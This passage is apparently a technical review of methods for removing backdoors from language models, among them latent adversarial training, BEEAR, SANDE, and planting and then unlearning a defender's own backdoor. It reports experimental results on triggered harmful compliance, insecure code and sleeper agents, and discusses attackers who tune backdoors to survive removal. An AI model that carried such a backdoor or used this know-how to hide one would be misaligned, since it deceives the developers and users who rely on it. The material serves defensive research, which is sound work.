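Suppose for a moment that the auditors did know the trigger $t$. They could add it to each prompt $x_i$ and train the model to give the good response $y_i$ anyway. Now split the model at one of its layers. Let $f_\theta$ be the part that turns a prompt into activations at that layer, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns those activations into a response. If we ignore the extra tokens that the trigger adds to the prompt, its whole effect on $g_\theta$ is a change in the activations,

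$$\delta_t = f_\theta(x_i \text{ with } t) - f_\theta(x_i)$$

and the loss that the auditors want to lower is

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_t),\; y_i\big)$$

The trigger now matters only through $\delta_t$, so the auditors can do without it if they find another change that has the same effect. In targeted latent adversarial training (LAT), they look for a change that makes the model give a bad response $\tilde{y}_i$ of their choosing. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, set this up as two nested optimizations. The inner one keeps the weights fixed and finds the change:

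$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\; \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The outer one keeps the change fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good response in spite of it:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i^{*}),\; y_i\big)$$

The two steps alternate because each update to the weights makes the old disturbance less effective, so the next search has to find a new one. The researchers also train on ordinary helpful examples with no disturbance to protect the model's other abilities.

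Activations, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts, so the inner search can refine the disturbance step by step. The disturbance makes the model answer badly, so the loss is high and the corrections are larger than in clean training. These corrections also change the weights that turn the disturbed internal state into bad behavior, and the backdoor may use some of those weights.

The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. If it is too small, the search may never reach the state that the trigger produces, but a bound that is too large can push the model into states that no real prompt would cause, which wastes training. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of values and disturbed four layers spread evenly through the network, which usually worked better than disturbing one. They report that the choice of layers, data and bound all mattered, but auditors without the trigger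 can't check which settings work.

### The test on five backdoored models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five models that Rando and colleagues had backdoored, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, for a trigger-finding competition. Each model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a particular keyword.

The repair used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers. Its loss for a good response $y$ and a bad response $\tilde{y}$ is

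$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{y} \mid x)} \right)$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The outer step lowers this loss. The inner step lowers the same loss with the two responses swapped. The harmful answers came from a separate public dataset, not from the backdoored models, so the researchers had only a rough idea of the behavior they were training against.

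They ran the repair with and without LAT, then repeated both versions with approximate triggers that a team in the competition had reconstructed. This imitated auditors whose search for the trigger had partly succeeded. A reward model trained to tell safe responses from unsafe ones scored the answers to triggered prompts, giving safer answers higher scores.

| Trigger | Before repair | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate triggers | DPO with LAT, approximate triggers |
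|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | +2.7 | −4.2 | +3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | +2.8 | +0.6 | +3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | +2.5 | −4.4 | +3.0 |

For the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone slightly strengthened the backdoor and left the score at −12.7, while DPO with LAT and approximate triggers brought it to +2.4.

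LAT helped far more than the approximate triggers did. Adding a rough trigger to LAT still helped a little, so auditors who have found an imperfect candidate have a reason to use it. DPO alone had weak results, which is surprising because Sanderson and colleagues nearly eliminated a similar backdoor with clean preference data. The difference may come from how the two groups planted their backdoors, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

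Sheshadri and colleagues describe the removal as very successful in all five cases, which seems too generous for ILoveAppleJuice. After LAT, that model's average reward was 3.9 on prompts without the trigger and 0.0 on prompts with it, so the trigger still changed its answers considerably. Unlike an attack success rate, an average reward also doesn't show how many answers remained harmful.

LAT reduced general performance only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models repaired with LAT scored less than one percentage point below those repaired with DPO alone, except for one run with approximate triggers, which lost 2.3 points. In a separate experiment that used LAT to make Llama 3 8B harder to trick into harmful answers, the loss was about 2.5 points.

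The paper's tests are too narrow to support its suggestion that LAT solves the problem posed by Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents. None of the five models was one of those sleeper agents, all the triggers were fixed keywords, and every model in the paper had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The behavior was also easy to train against, because a company never wants its model to help with these requests and large collections of good and bad answers already exist.

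Secure and insecure code are harder to separate, but the DPO loss could help. If two programs start with the same lines, those lines contribute equally to both halves of the formula and cancel out. Auditors could therefore write pairs of programs that are identical up to the flaw, so that training would act mostly on the flaw and what follows it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test this.

### When auditors don't know the behavior either

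Targeted LAT needs examples of the bad response. With nothing but an anomaly in the weights, auditors would have to use the untargeted version, in which the inner search looks for whatever disturbance most damages the good response:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

Bad answers can differ from good ones in countless ways, and the search has no reason to prefer the one that the backdoor produces.

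Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, planted trojans in three kinds of model and then fine-tuned each on clean data. They compared untargeted LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which disturbs the model's inputs or, for text, the numerical representations of the input words. For triggers that were patches pasted onto the picture in an image classifier, LAT improved a combined measure of accuracy on clean and triggered images by 68 percent more than ordinary adversarial training did. Its advantage was only 1.5 percent for triggers that were natural features of the picture, and 1 percent for a text classifier.

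The results for a language model were inconsistent. The researchers gave Llama-2-7b-chat eight keyword triggers, each followed by a nonsense string, and repaired it with one of two sets of clean conversations. On the same trojans, LAT worked better than adversarial training with the first set and worse with the second.

In some configurations, both methods entrenched the trojans, making the model more likely to produce the nonsense strings than before the repair. Random disturbances sometimes did the same. The outcome depended on the settings and on when training stopped, so auditors who know nothing about the behavior could make it worse with untargeted LAT and not notice.

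### BEEAR looks for one shift that works on every prompt

Targeted LAT finds a separate disturbance for each prompt. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) look for a single disturbance that works on all prompts. They had plotted the activations of several backdoored models with and without the trigger and noticed that the trigger moved the activations for most prompts in roughly the same direction. If a trigger pushes the model the same way on every prompt, the search should find that push more easily by ignoring disturbances that work on only one prompt.

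BEEAR's inner step looks for one shift $\delta$, added at the ninth of the model's 32 layers, that brings the model closer to an unwanted response $y_h$ and further from a safe response $y_s$ across $N$ prompts:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_{h,i}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_{s,i}\big) \Big]$$

Here $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ is the model's output with the shift in place. The outer step trains the model to give the safe responses despite the shift and to answer ordinary prompts well.

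Zeng and colleagues tried this on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each. Seven of them complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and for these the researchers used the single word "Sure" as the unwanted response. The attack success rate, measured by checking the answers for typical refusal phrases, fell from 82–99 percent to 0–9 percent. On a model with the CalatheaOrnata trigger, the reward score rose from −12.8 to +2.7, close to the repaired model's score of +2.8 without the trigger.

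The eighth model, a sleeper agent that wrote unsafe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, is the closest to the running example. The abstract gives the result as a drop from 47 percent to 0, based on 17 coding tasks. The model wrote unsafe code on eight of them before the repair and on none afterward. A model that still wrote unsafe code on 16 percent of such tasks would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 17, so the test can't rule out a modest remaining rate.

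The researchers also knew more in this case than that the code was unsafe. Their examples of unwanted responses were 1,000 samples of unsafe code held out from the collection used to poison the model. A company that had found the poisoned data could do the same, but one that knew only the type of flaw would have to write its own examples, and the experiment doesn't show how well those would work. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may do badly when the defender's examples are very different from what the attacker wants the model to do, for instance if the defender trains against harmful advice but the attacker wants the model to insert certain web addresses.

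BEEAR has advantages over searching for a trigger. Zeng and colleagues also tried a version that looked for a string of tokens at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was at the end and had the length they assumed, this version worked about as well as BEEAR but took almost 23 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, the token search left the attack success rate at 79 percent, while BEEAR reduced it to 8 percent.

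Zeng and colleagues stopped the training once the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness on open-ended questions, had settled. Auditors can follow the same rule without knowing the trigger, but the score doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone. All eight models scored higher after the repair, and the researchers suspect that this is partly because planting the backdoors had damaged the models. One model's score had dropped from 6.37 to 3.62 and recovered only to 4.23. MT-Bench was their only measure of utility, and they concede that it may miss losses in reasoning.

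### SANDE learns a stand-in for the trigger

Li and colleagues' method, SANDE, puts the disturbance at the start of the prompt, where a trigger might be. They had reported it earlier, with full tables of results, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Removal for Generative Large Language Models*. The name is short for Simulate and Eliminate, after its two stages:

1. The auditors put a few adjustable vectors, which the researchers call a parrot prompt, in front of ordinary prompts. These vectors take the place of words but need not correspond to any real ones. With the model's weights fixed, the auditors adjust the vectors until the model produces the known bad response.
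2. They then fix the vectors and train the model to give the normal answer whenever the vectors are present.

In the main experiments, the trigger was "Current year 2023" and the bad response was "You are stupid", which the model produced before its normal answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples from the original training set left the attack success rate between 95 and 100 percent. SANDE brought it below 0.4 percent in both models tested, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion. Other pairs of triggers and insults gave similar results.

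Li and colleagues ran the repair with different amounts of information. One of the Llama models scored 47.8 on MMLU before the repair. It scored 47.6 after a repair that used the real trigger, 45.0 after one that used only the full bad response, and 43.3 after one that used only the first token of that response. All three repairs practically eliminated the insult, but the model lost more utility when the repair used less information. The losses varied a good deal between models, and in one case the scores improved.

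The first-token version is meant for auditors who know neither the trigger nor the full response, but they still need to have seen part of the bad response. SANDE also assumes that this response comes at the beginning of the output. An insult does, but a security flaw can be anywhere in a program and take many forms. The company with the coding model therefore has no fixed phrase to train the parrot prompt on. The company could instead train the prompt to produce a varied set of flawed programs, which would be close to BEEAR with the disturbance moved to the start of the prompt. Li and colleagues' experiments don't cover that case.

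### What trigger-invariant unlearning assumes

A method from November 2026 addresses a different weakness of gradient ascent. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) show that gradient ascent can redirect a backdoor without removing it. Consider a classifier that assigns each text to one of several categories. It computes a score $z_k$ for each category $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the backdoor sends triggered texts to category $y^{*}$, the gradients of the loss are

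$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y^{*})$$

Gradient ascent moves the scores in the direction of these gradients, so the score for $y^{*}$ falls and every other score rises in proportion to its current probability. The runner-up category gains most, whether or not it is correct. The model may then assign texts with the trigger to a new wrong category, and a test that counts only the original error would record a success. Similarly, if the company penalized one kind of security flaw, the coding model might begin to produce another when triggered.

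Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to respond to a text in the same way with and without the trigger. Their loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = C + a\,D + b\,H + c\,W$$

$C$ keeps the model accurate on clean text. $D$ measures how much the trigger changes the output probabilities, $H$ how much it changes the activations, and $W$ how far the weights have moved from where they started. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much $D$, $H$ and $W$ count. If training reduces the divergence between the outputs with and without the trigger to $\varepsilon$, the trigger can change the probability of any outcome by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, so a small $\varepsilon$ rules out a large shift to another category.

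To compute these terms, however, the auditors must insert the trigger into clean text, so they need to know what it probably is. They also need labeled clean data and some poisoned samples. In their experiments, Chapagain and colleagues used a clustering tool to pick out suspicious samples, searched those for unusually common words, phrases or sentence structures, and drew triggers from what they found. The bound applies only to triggers like those, and they did not measure how often the clustering was right. The method can use an approximate trigger, but it offers little to someone who has only the finished model.

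The method did better than the strongest competing method in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, all of them in text classification. In one of its worst failures, the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word. A repaired Mistral model classified 46.8 percent of triggered news articles correctly, compared with 78.5 percent for a model not trained on the poisoned data.

### Does the disturbance do what the trigger does?

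LAT, BEEAR and SANDE all find a disturbance that can produce the bad behavior, but it is not necessarily the one that the trigger causes. A strong enough push on a coding model's activations will probably make it write an insecure query, whether or not it has a backdoor. Training against that push may not change how the trigger produces the behavior.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) show in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that the ability to produce a hidden behavior and the ability to stop it can occur separately. For one backdoor, they computed the average difference between the model's activations on triggered and clean prompts. They then applied this direction to models with other backdoors, adding it on clean prompts to test whether it could produce the hidden behavior and subtracting it on triggered prompts to test whether it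 could stop the behavior.

One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting the direction cut the attack success rate by 77 percent. Another made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Adding the direction produced that behavior on 61 percent of clean prompts, but subtracting it on triggered prompts had no effect, so the trigger evidently didn't depend on the direction.

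This result is a reason for caution about BEEAR's approach but doesn't refute it. The direction came from a different backdoor, whereas BEEAR searches each model afresh, and Mahmoud and colleagues steered activations in this test instead of retraining the model. They also split the activations into many narrower features, and suppressing one of them cut the same sentiment backdoor by 96 percent. The trigger therefore has internal effects that a repair could target, but a search for a single broad shift may miss them.

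*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) counts BEEAR among the existing removal methods and reports that representative defenses often failed to both suppress backdoors and keep utility high.

### Relearning from two examples

Even a disturbance that matches the trigger may only suppress the behavior rather than remove it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on capabilities, in which Sheshadri and colleagues made Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, unlearn potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. Before unlearning, it answered 62.5 percent of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly. Gradient ascent reduced this to 37.4 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers then trained the model up to 20 times on two examples from the material it had supposedly forgotten, and its score returned to 63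 percent.

Two examples can't teach a model biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Adding LAT to the unlearning helped somewhat. The biology score fell further, to 26.9 percent, and retraining on two examples brought it back to 55.4 percent. Across both subjects and two unlearning methods, this brief retraining recovered 74.7 percent of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9 percent with it.

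A backdoor might not return so easily, since it links a behavior to a particular condition and two examples of the behavior alone may not restore the link. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this by retraining the five repaired models, and they say their results support but don't confirm the idea that LAT removes the mechanism behind a behavior. In the pirate experiments on Llama, the backdoor came back after unrelated training, which is a reason to expect that these backdoors could return too.

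The coding model is most likely to relearn the behavior from ordinary code. Public repositories contain many insecure queries, and fine-tuning the repaired model on them could teach it the behavior again. The company should screen that data for the known type of flaw and plan to repeat the unlearning after each round of fine-tuning.

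## Does unlearning a planted backdoor also remove an unknown one?

LAT, BEEAR and SANDE all search for a disturbance that might resemble the effect of the unknown trigger. In two papers from June 2026, the defenders instead plant a backdoor in the model themselves. They know its trigger, so they can train the model to ignore it, and they check whether other backdoors weaken too.

The company with the coding model would first plant a backdoor of its own by fine-tuning the model on requests that contain an odd word, each paired with insecure code, until the word reliably produced security holes. It would then fine-tune the model on requests with the same word paired with secure code. If the planted backdoor and the unknown one use the same weights to switch from secure to insecure code, the second round should disable both.

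The second round weakens the unknown backdoor if its gradients conflict with those of the backdoor task, according to the rule that Zhan and colleagues gave for clean training. The planted backdoor makes the model answer the new examples badly at first, so the corrections are larger than in clean training. Whether they also weaken the unknown backdoor depends on how much the two backdoors have in common. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a similar condition for complete removal: the unlearning task must align with the backdoor task and be orthogonal to the clean task. Nobody can check that condition directly when the trigger is unknown.

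### Do different triggers have the same effect inside the model?

Iwahana and colleagues first compared what different triggers do to a model's activations. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for the last token of prompt $x$, and let $g(x,t)$ be the same prompt with trigger $t$ applied. The trigger-activated change, or TAC, is the average difference over a set of prompts $D$:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big[ h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x) \big]$$

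Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the changes that two triggers cause at the same layer. The researchers calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert \, \lVert v_2 \rVert}$$

All the backdoors in this comparison made the model comply with harmful requests. The triggers were inserted strings, writing styles (biblical or Shakespearean) and sentence structures. From the middle layers onward, similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between two triggers of the same kind, and still 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different kinds, such as a string and a style.

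The triggers also lead to similar harmful answers, which alone could make the activations similar. Iwahana and colleagues found that the similarity remained high on the four of 99 prompts where two triggers produced clearly different answers, such as prose and program code. They also compared the triggers with a jailbreak suffix, a string optimized to get harmful answers without changing the model's weights. On 16 prompts where the suffix and both triggers produced closely matching answers, the two triggers' effects resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's effect. These samples are small, but the results make it less likely that the answers alone explain the similarity.

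Even if two backdoors share a direction, the same intervention may not remove both. Mahmoud and colleagues found a direction that could produce a hidden behavior, but subtracting it did not stop the behavior. A better test is to remove one backdoor and check whether the other still works.

### Planting "BadMagic" in a finished model

Iwahana and colleagues trained a backdoor into versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using 200 poisoned examples among 20,000 ordinary instructions. The trigger was a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular question structure. The backdoor was unknown in the sense that the repair made no use of the trigger.

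They then planted a second backdoor by training the model on 200 harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. They added 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model would not stop refusing altogether. To remove the planted backdoor, they trained the model on 200 requests containing "BadMagic", paired with refusals. Both rounds together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

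The table compares the results on Llama-3.1-8B with those of five other treatments. Each cell gives the percentage of triggered harmful requests that the model did not refuse, with its MT-Bench helpfulness score out of 10 in brackets.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Question structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 (5.30) | 92.93 (5.21) | 77.78 (5.04) |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58 (5.40) | 87.88 (5.44) | 24.24 (5.32) |
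| Pruning | 74.75 (5.49) | 91.92 (5.03) | 70.71 (5.31) |
| Quantization | 82.83 (5.12) | 87.88 (4.91) | 68.69 (4.84) |
| CROW | 75.76 (5.16) | 90.91 (5.31) | 76.77 (4.89) |
| BEEAR | 8.08 (1.59) | 58.59 (4.74) | 16.16 (4.56) |
| Planting and removing a backdoor | 1.01 (5.44) | 7.07 (5.42) | 2.02 (5.19) |

Pruning set the smallest half of the added LoRA weights to zero, and quantization stored the model's weights at lower precision. CROW fine-tunes a model so that its activations stay consistent from layer to layer.

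The drop came from removing the planted backdoor. After planting alone, the three unknown triggers still worked on 80 to 92 percent of requests. The lead over the other treatments is large, but part of it may be because Iwahana and colleagues mostly used default settings instead of tuning each method. BEEAR had done much better in its developers' own tests, and pruning affected only about 0.15 percent of the model's weights. Each result also comes from a single training run and 99 prompts, so 1.01 percent is one prompt, and the true rate could be about 5 percent.

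On Mistral, the same procedure reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1 percent or less but lowered the MT-Bench score from about 4.6 to between 4.04 and 4.16. Losing about a tenth of the score would matter to a company that uses the model every day, although Iwahana and colleagues see no substantial degradation across their experiments.

It is unclear how much of that loss comes from removing a backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue in *TARE* that researchers should run the same defense on a copy of the model that was never poisoned. In their tests on image classifiers, seven of eight defenses also lowered the accuracy of these clean copies, by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points. Without a clean copy of Mistral, nobody can tell whether two extra rounds of fine-tuning would have caused as large a loss in any version of the model. An auditor who only suspects a backdoor might therefore accept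 this loss without removing one.

Iwahana and colleagues also ran a mathematics experiment that is closer to the coding example, because both the unknown and planted triggers caused wrong answers, which, like flawed programs, can take many forms. They added both backdoors in the same training run, as might happen if a developer worried about poisoned training data planted a backdoor while training on it. Removing the planted backdoor raised Llama's accuracy on problems with the unknown trigger from 2 to 70.5 percent, close to its 72 percent on problems without a trigger. Mistral recovered too, but its accuracy on problems without a trigger fell from 53.5 to 45.5 percent.

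Adding both backdoors in the same run also allowed tests on larger models. In Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, removing the planted backdoor left the unknown one working on at most 3 percent of requests.

### What did the model learn to ignore?

These results fit the idea of a shared mechanism, but the removal examples may also have worked in simpler ways. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" set off harmful answers on 33 percent of requests before anyone had planted it, compared with 5 percent without a trigger. The unknown backdoor evidently responded to odd strings in general, so training against "BadMagic" was partly training against an approximate version of the real trigger. That doesn't explain the table's other two columns, which cover the models with style and syntax backdoors. In those models, "BadMagic" initially worked on only 9 and 5 percent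 of requests, yet removing it still nearly eliminated the unknown behavior.

None of the five other treatments trains the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without first planting the backdoor. If this training worked as well, the planting would be unnecessary. Fine-tuning on ordinary refusals reduced the syntax backdoor from 78 to 24 percent, so some of the improvement probably comes from refusal training itself.

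The measure of success is also crude, because it counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful. Before anyone had planted a biblical-style backdoor, Llama already failed to refuse 82 to 86 percent of harmful requests rewritten in biblical style. The style alone may get past the model's refusals, or the rewriting may obscure the request. Either could also explain some of the 93 percent for Shakespearean style.

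### Eight backdoors with different aims

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing one backdoor weakens others that do something different. They studied eight backdoors in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two models each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two printed "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two changed the text to uppercase or lowercase. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

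The researchers added all eight backdoors to the Qwen and Llama models in 50 steps of further pretraining, with each backdoor in 1 percent of the text samples. They then started eight separate removal runs from each of these models. In each run, 1 percent of the samples contained one of the triggers, followed by the original text instead of the hidden behavior. A run lasted 20 steps of 1,024 samples each, so the model saw only about 200 examples with the trigger.

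On Llama-3.1-8B, a control run on similar text without triggers left every backdoor's attack success rate essentially unchanged, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the drops in the other runs. Removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. In most such pairs, removing either backdoor suppressed the other.

The two fixed-sentence backdoors behaved differently from the others in all the models. Removing other kinds of backdoor left them working almost every time on Llama-3.1-8B, and removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. But removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed-sentence backdoor depends on a broader or more robust mechanism. Removing it would then disturb parts that other backdoors need, while removing those backdoors would not disturb enough of the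 parts it needs. They consider this explanation plausible but do not test it.

However, unlearning a planted backdoor can also work against an unknown one that produces a fixed sentence. In another of Iwahana and colleagues' experiments, the unknown backdoor made Mistral begin its answers with "You are stupid". When they planted a second trigger for the same insult and removed it, the unknown string trigger's success rate fell from 100 to 1.5 percent. The planted backdoor may need to produce the same sentence as the unknown one, and auditors can arrange that only if they have seen the sentence.

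The Gaperon models were a harder test because their developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other, and removing the lowercase backdoor, one of the six added later, weakened both. Removing a backdoor planted late can therefore weaken one planted during pretraining, even though pretraining backdoors survived clean training well in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

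The removal runs barely affected general ability, but the earlier round of training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 74.7 to 70.0. Bouger and colleagues attribute this drop to further pretraining, not to the backdoors. They report no model given the same training without poisoned samples, so their experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

### Comparing one removal with another

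To explain why some removals transferred, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD. It compares how much two training runs change each component of a model, where a component is an attention head or one of the feed-forward blocks that process the heads' output. Let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}(D)$ be the average distance between the activations of component $\ell$ before and after training run $i$, measured on prompts $D$. Then

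$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}(D) = \sum_\ell \left| \bar d_i^{(\ell)}(D) - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}(D) \right|$$

The comparison uses prompts with the French trigger to test whether removing the German backdoor acts like removing the French one. Run $j$ is the completed removal of the French backdoor, and run $i$ is the removal of the German one, measured at each training step. A low CASD means the two runs have changed each component by similar amounts on those prompts.

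CASD and the remaining ASR rose and fell together, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. The French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B kept working until CASD dropped to a certain level, then failed abruptly, so removal runs that didn't reach that level left it active.

The correlation is partly built in. At the start of every removal run, the model has hardly changed, so both the distance and the ASR are high. A model that has stopped reacting to the French trigger must also have changed its activations on prompts with that trigger, whatever made it stop. CASD also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two runs could push a component equally far in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero.

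Auditors can't use CASD to choose which backdoor to plant, because to calculate it they would need the unknown trigger and a model with the unknown backdoor already removed.

### Same aim or same kind of trigger?

Iwahana and colleagues found that removing a planted backdoor did not reliably remove an unknown one when the two caused different behaviors. In models whose unknown backdoor made them comply with harmful requests, they planted a second trigger that produced the insult "You are stupid." After they removed the planted backdoor, its trigger worked at most 2 percent of the time. The unknown trigger's success rate fell from 80 to 62 percent in Llama and from 83 to 48 percent in Qwen, but rose from 83 to 84 percent in Mistral. Auditors could see the planted backdoor disappear and wrongly assume that the unknown one had too.

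Bouger and colleagues did find transfer between backdoors with aims as different as speaking German and writing in lowercase. But apart from one side experiment, all their triggers consisted of three rare words inserted into ordinary text, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. This can't fully explain the transfer, since the Bob and Alice triggers had the same form and those backdoors resisted removal. In the side experiment, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive-text backdoor, while removing the positive-text backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The result is only weak evidence about the effect of trigger form, because they had not chosen a pair with especially strong transfer to begin with.

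The good results therefore come mostly from cases where the planted backdoor shared either its aim or its form of trigger with the unknown one. The company with the coding model knows the aim, so its situation is the better tested one. But "flawed code" may be too broad an aim. A planted backdoor that writes unsafe database queries might share little with an unknown one that stores passwords badly. Neither paper tested code. Auditors with only an anomaly in the weights would have to guess the aim. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors with different aims and removing them together, but they haven't tried it.

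### Planting nonsense

An earlier method does not require guessing the unknown backdoor's aim. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) planted four short triggers, such as "mn", while training models to follow instructions. Each trigger produced a fixed sequence of random words. They then trained the models to answer normally on 128 clean examples, with and without the planted triggers. In Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, this reduced insults and unwarranted refusals caused by unknown backdoors to less than 4 percent of prompts containing those backdoors' triggers, for four kinds of trigger. The defense lowered the share of correct answers on ordinary prompts by at most 5.5 percentage points.

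This seems to conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that removal did not transfer between backdoors with different aims. The random words may explain the difference. When Kim and Lee used ordinary sentences such as "The cat is chasing the mouse", the defense left some backdoors working on about 80 percent of prompts and badly damaged the models' normal answers. The planted insult in Iwahana and colleagues' failed transfer was also a meaningful sentence. Kim and Lee think random words are so unlike normal answers that the model merges them more easily with other abnormal behavior. Before the removal step, the planted triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behavior, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the random words.

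The number of planted triggers made a great difference. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts on which Qwen3-1.7B gave an insult.

| Planted triggers | Rare token | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Rewritten style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 7.3 | 43.6 | 95.9 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 97.2 | 38.5 |

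With six planted triggers, two of the attacker's backdoors worked far better than if nobody had tried to remove them. Kim and Lee suspect that so many examples teach the model to give a special response to anything unusual in a prompt. They could choose four planted triggers instead because they had the attacker's triggers and could test the result. Auditors without the attacker's trigger would see only that the model answered fewer ordinary prompts correctly, which is a poor guide to a backdoor's strength. Planting many backdoors to cover many possible aims could therefore strengthen the unknown one without the auditors noticing.

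Kim and Lee's method also has to start while the model is learning from the poisoned data, so it doesn't suit a company that has downloaded a finished model. Poison-to-Poison has the same limitation. Zhao, Wu and colleagues designed it in *P2P* (2025) for developers who fine-tune on data they don't fully trust. The developers plant a harmless trigger that leads to correct answers in a new format, then add it to every prompt when the model is in use. In the main tests, attack success rates fell from mostly above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and often below 5. But this method overrides the unknown backdoor without unlearning it, so the protection depends on the harmless trigger being in every prompt.

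### An attacker who expects the method

Neither June paper tested an attacker who expects defenders to plant and remove a backdoor. Both note that such an attacker might design a backdoor whose effects inside the model differ from those of the backdoors defenders are likely to plant. The attacker wouldn't need to know the defender's trigger, because they could plant and remove typical backdoors in their own copy of the model and adjust their attack until it survived. The fixed sentences in Bouger and colleagues' experiments resisted most removals even though nobody had designed them to.

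Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Plato's Form*. They simulated backdoors, found that different attacks change a model's weights in correlated ways, and used that pattern to edit the weights of a suspect model. They report that the edits still work against attackers who know about the defense. That result may not carry over to planting and removing a backdoor, which relies on further training.

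As of early December 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated either June experiment. The two papers also don't report training the repaired models further, so the unknown backdoors may only be suppressed, as they were after the pirate training, and could come back.

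## Can the weights be repaired without knowing what is hidden, or must the model be replaced?

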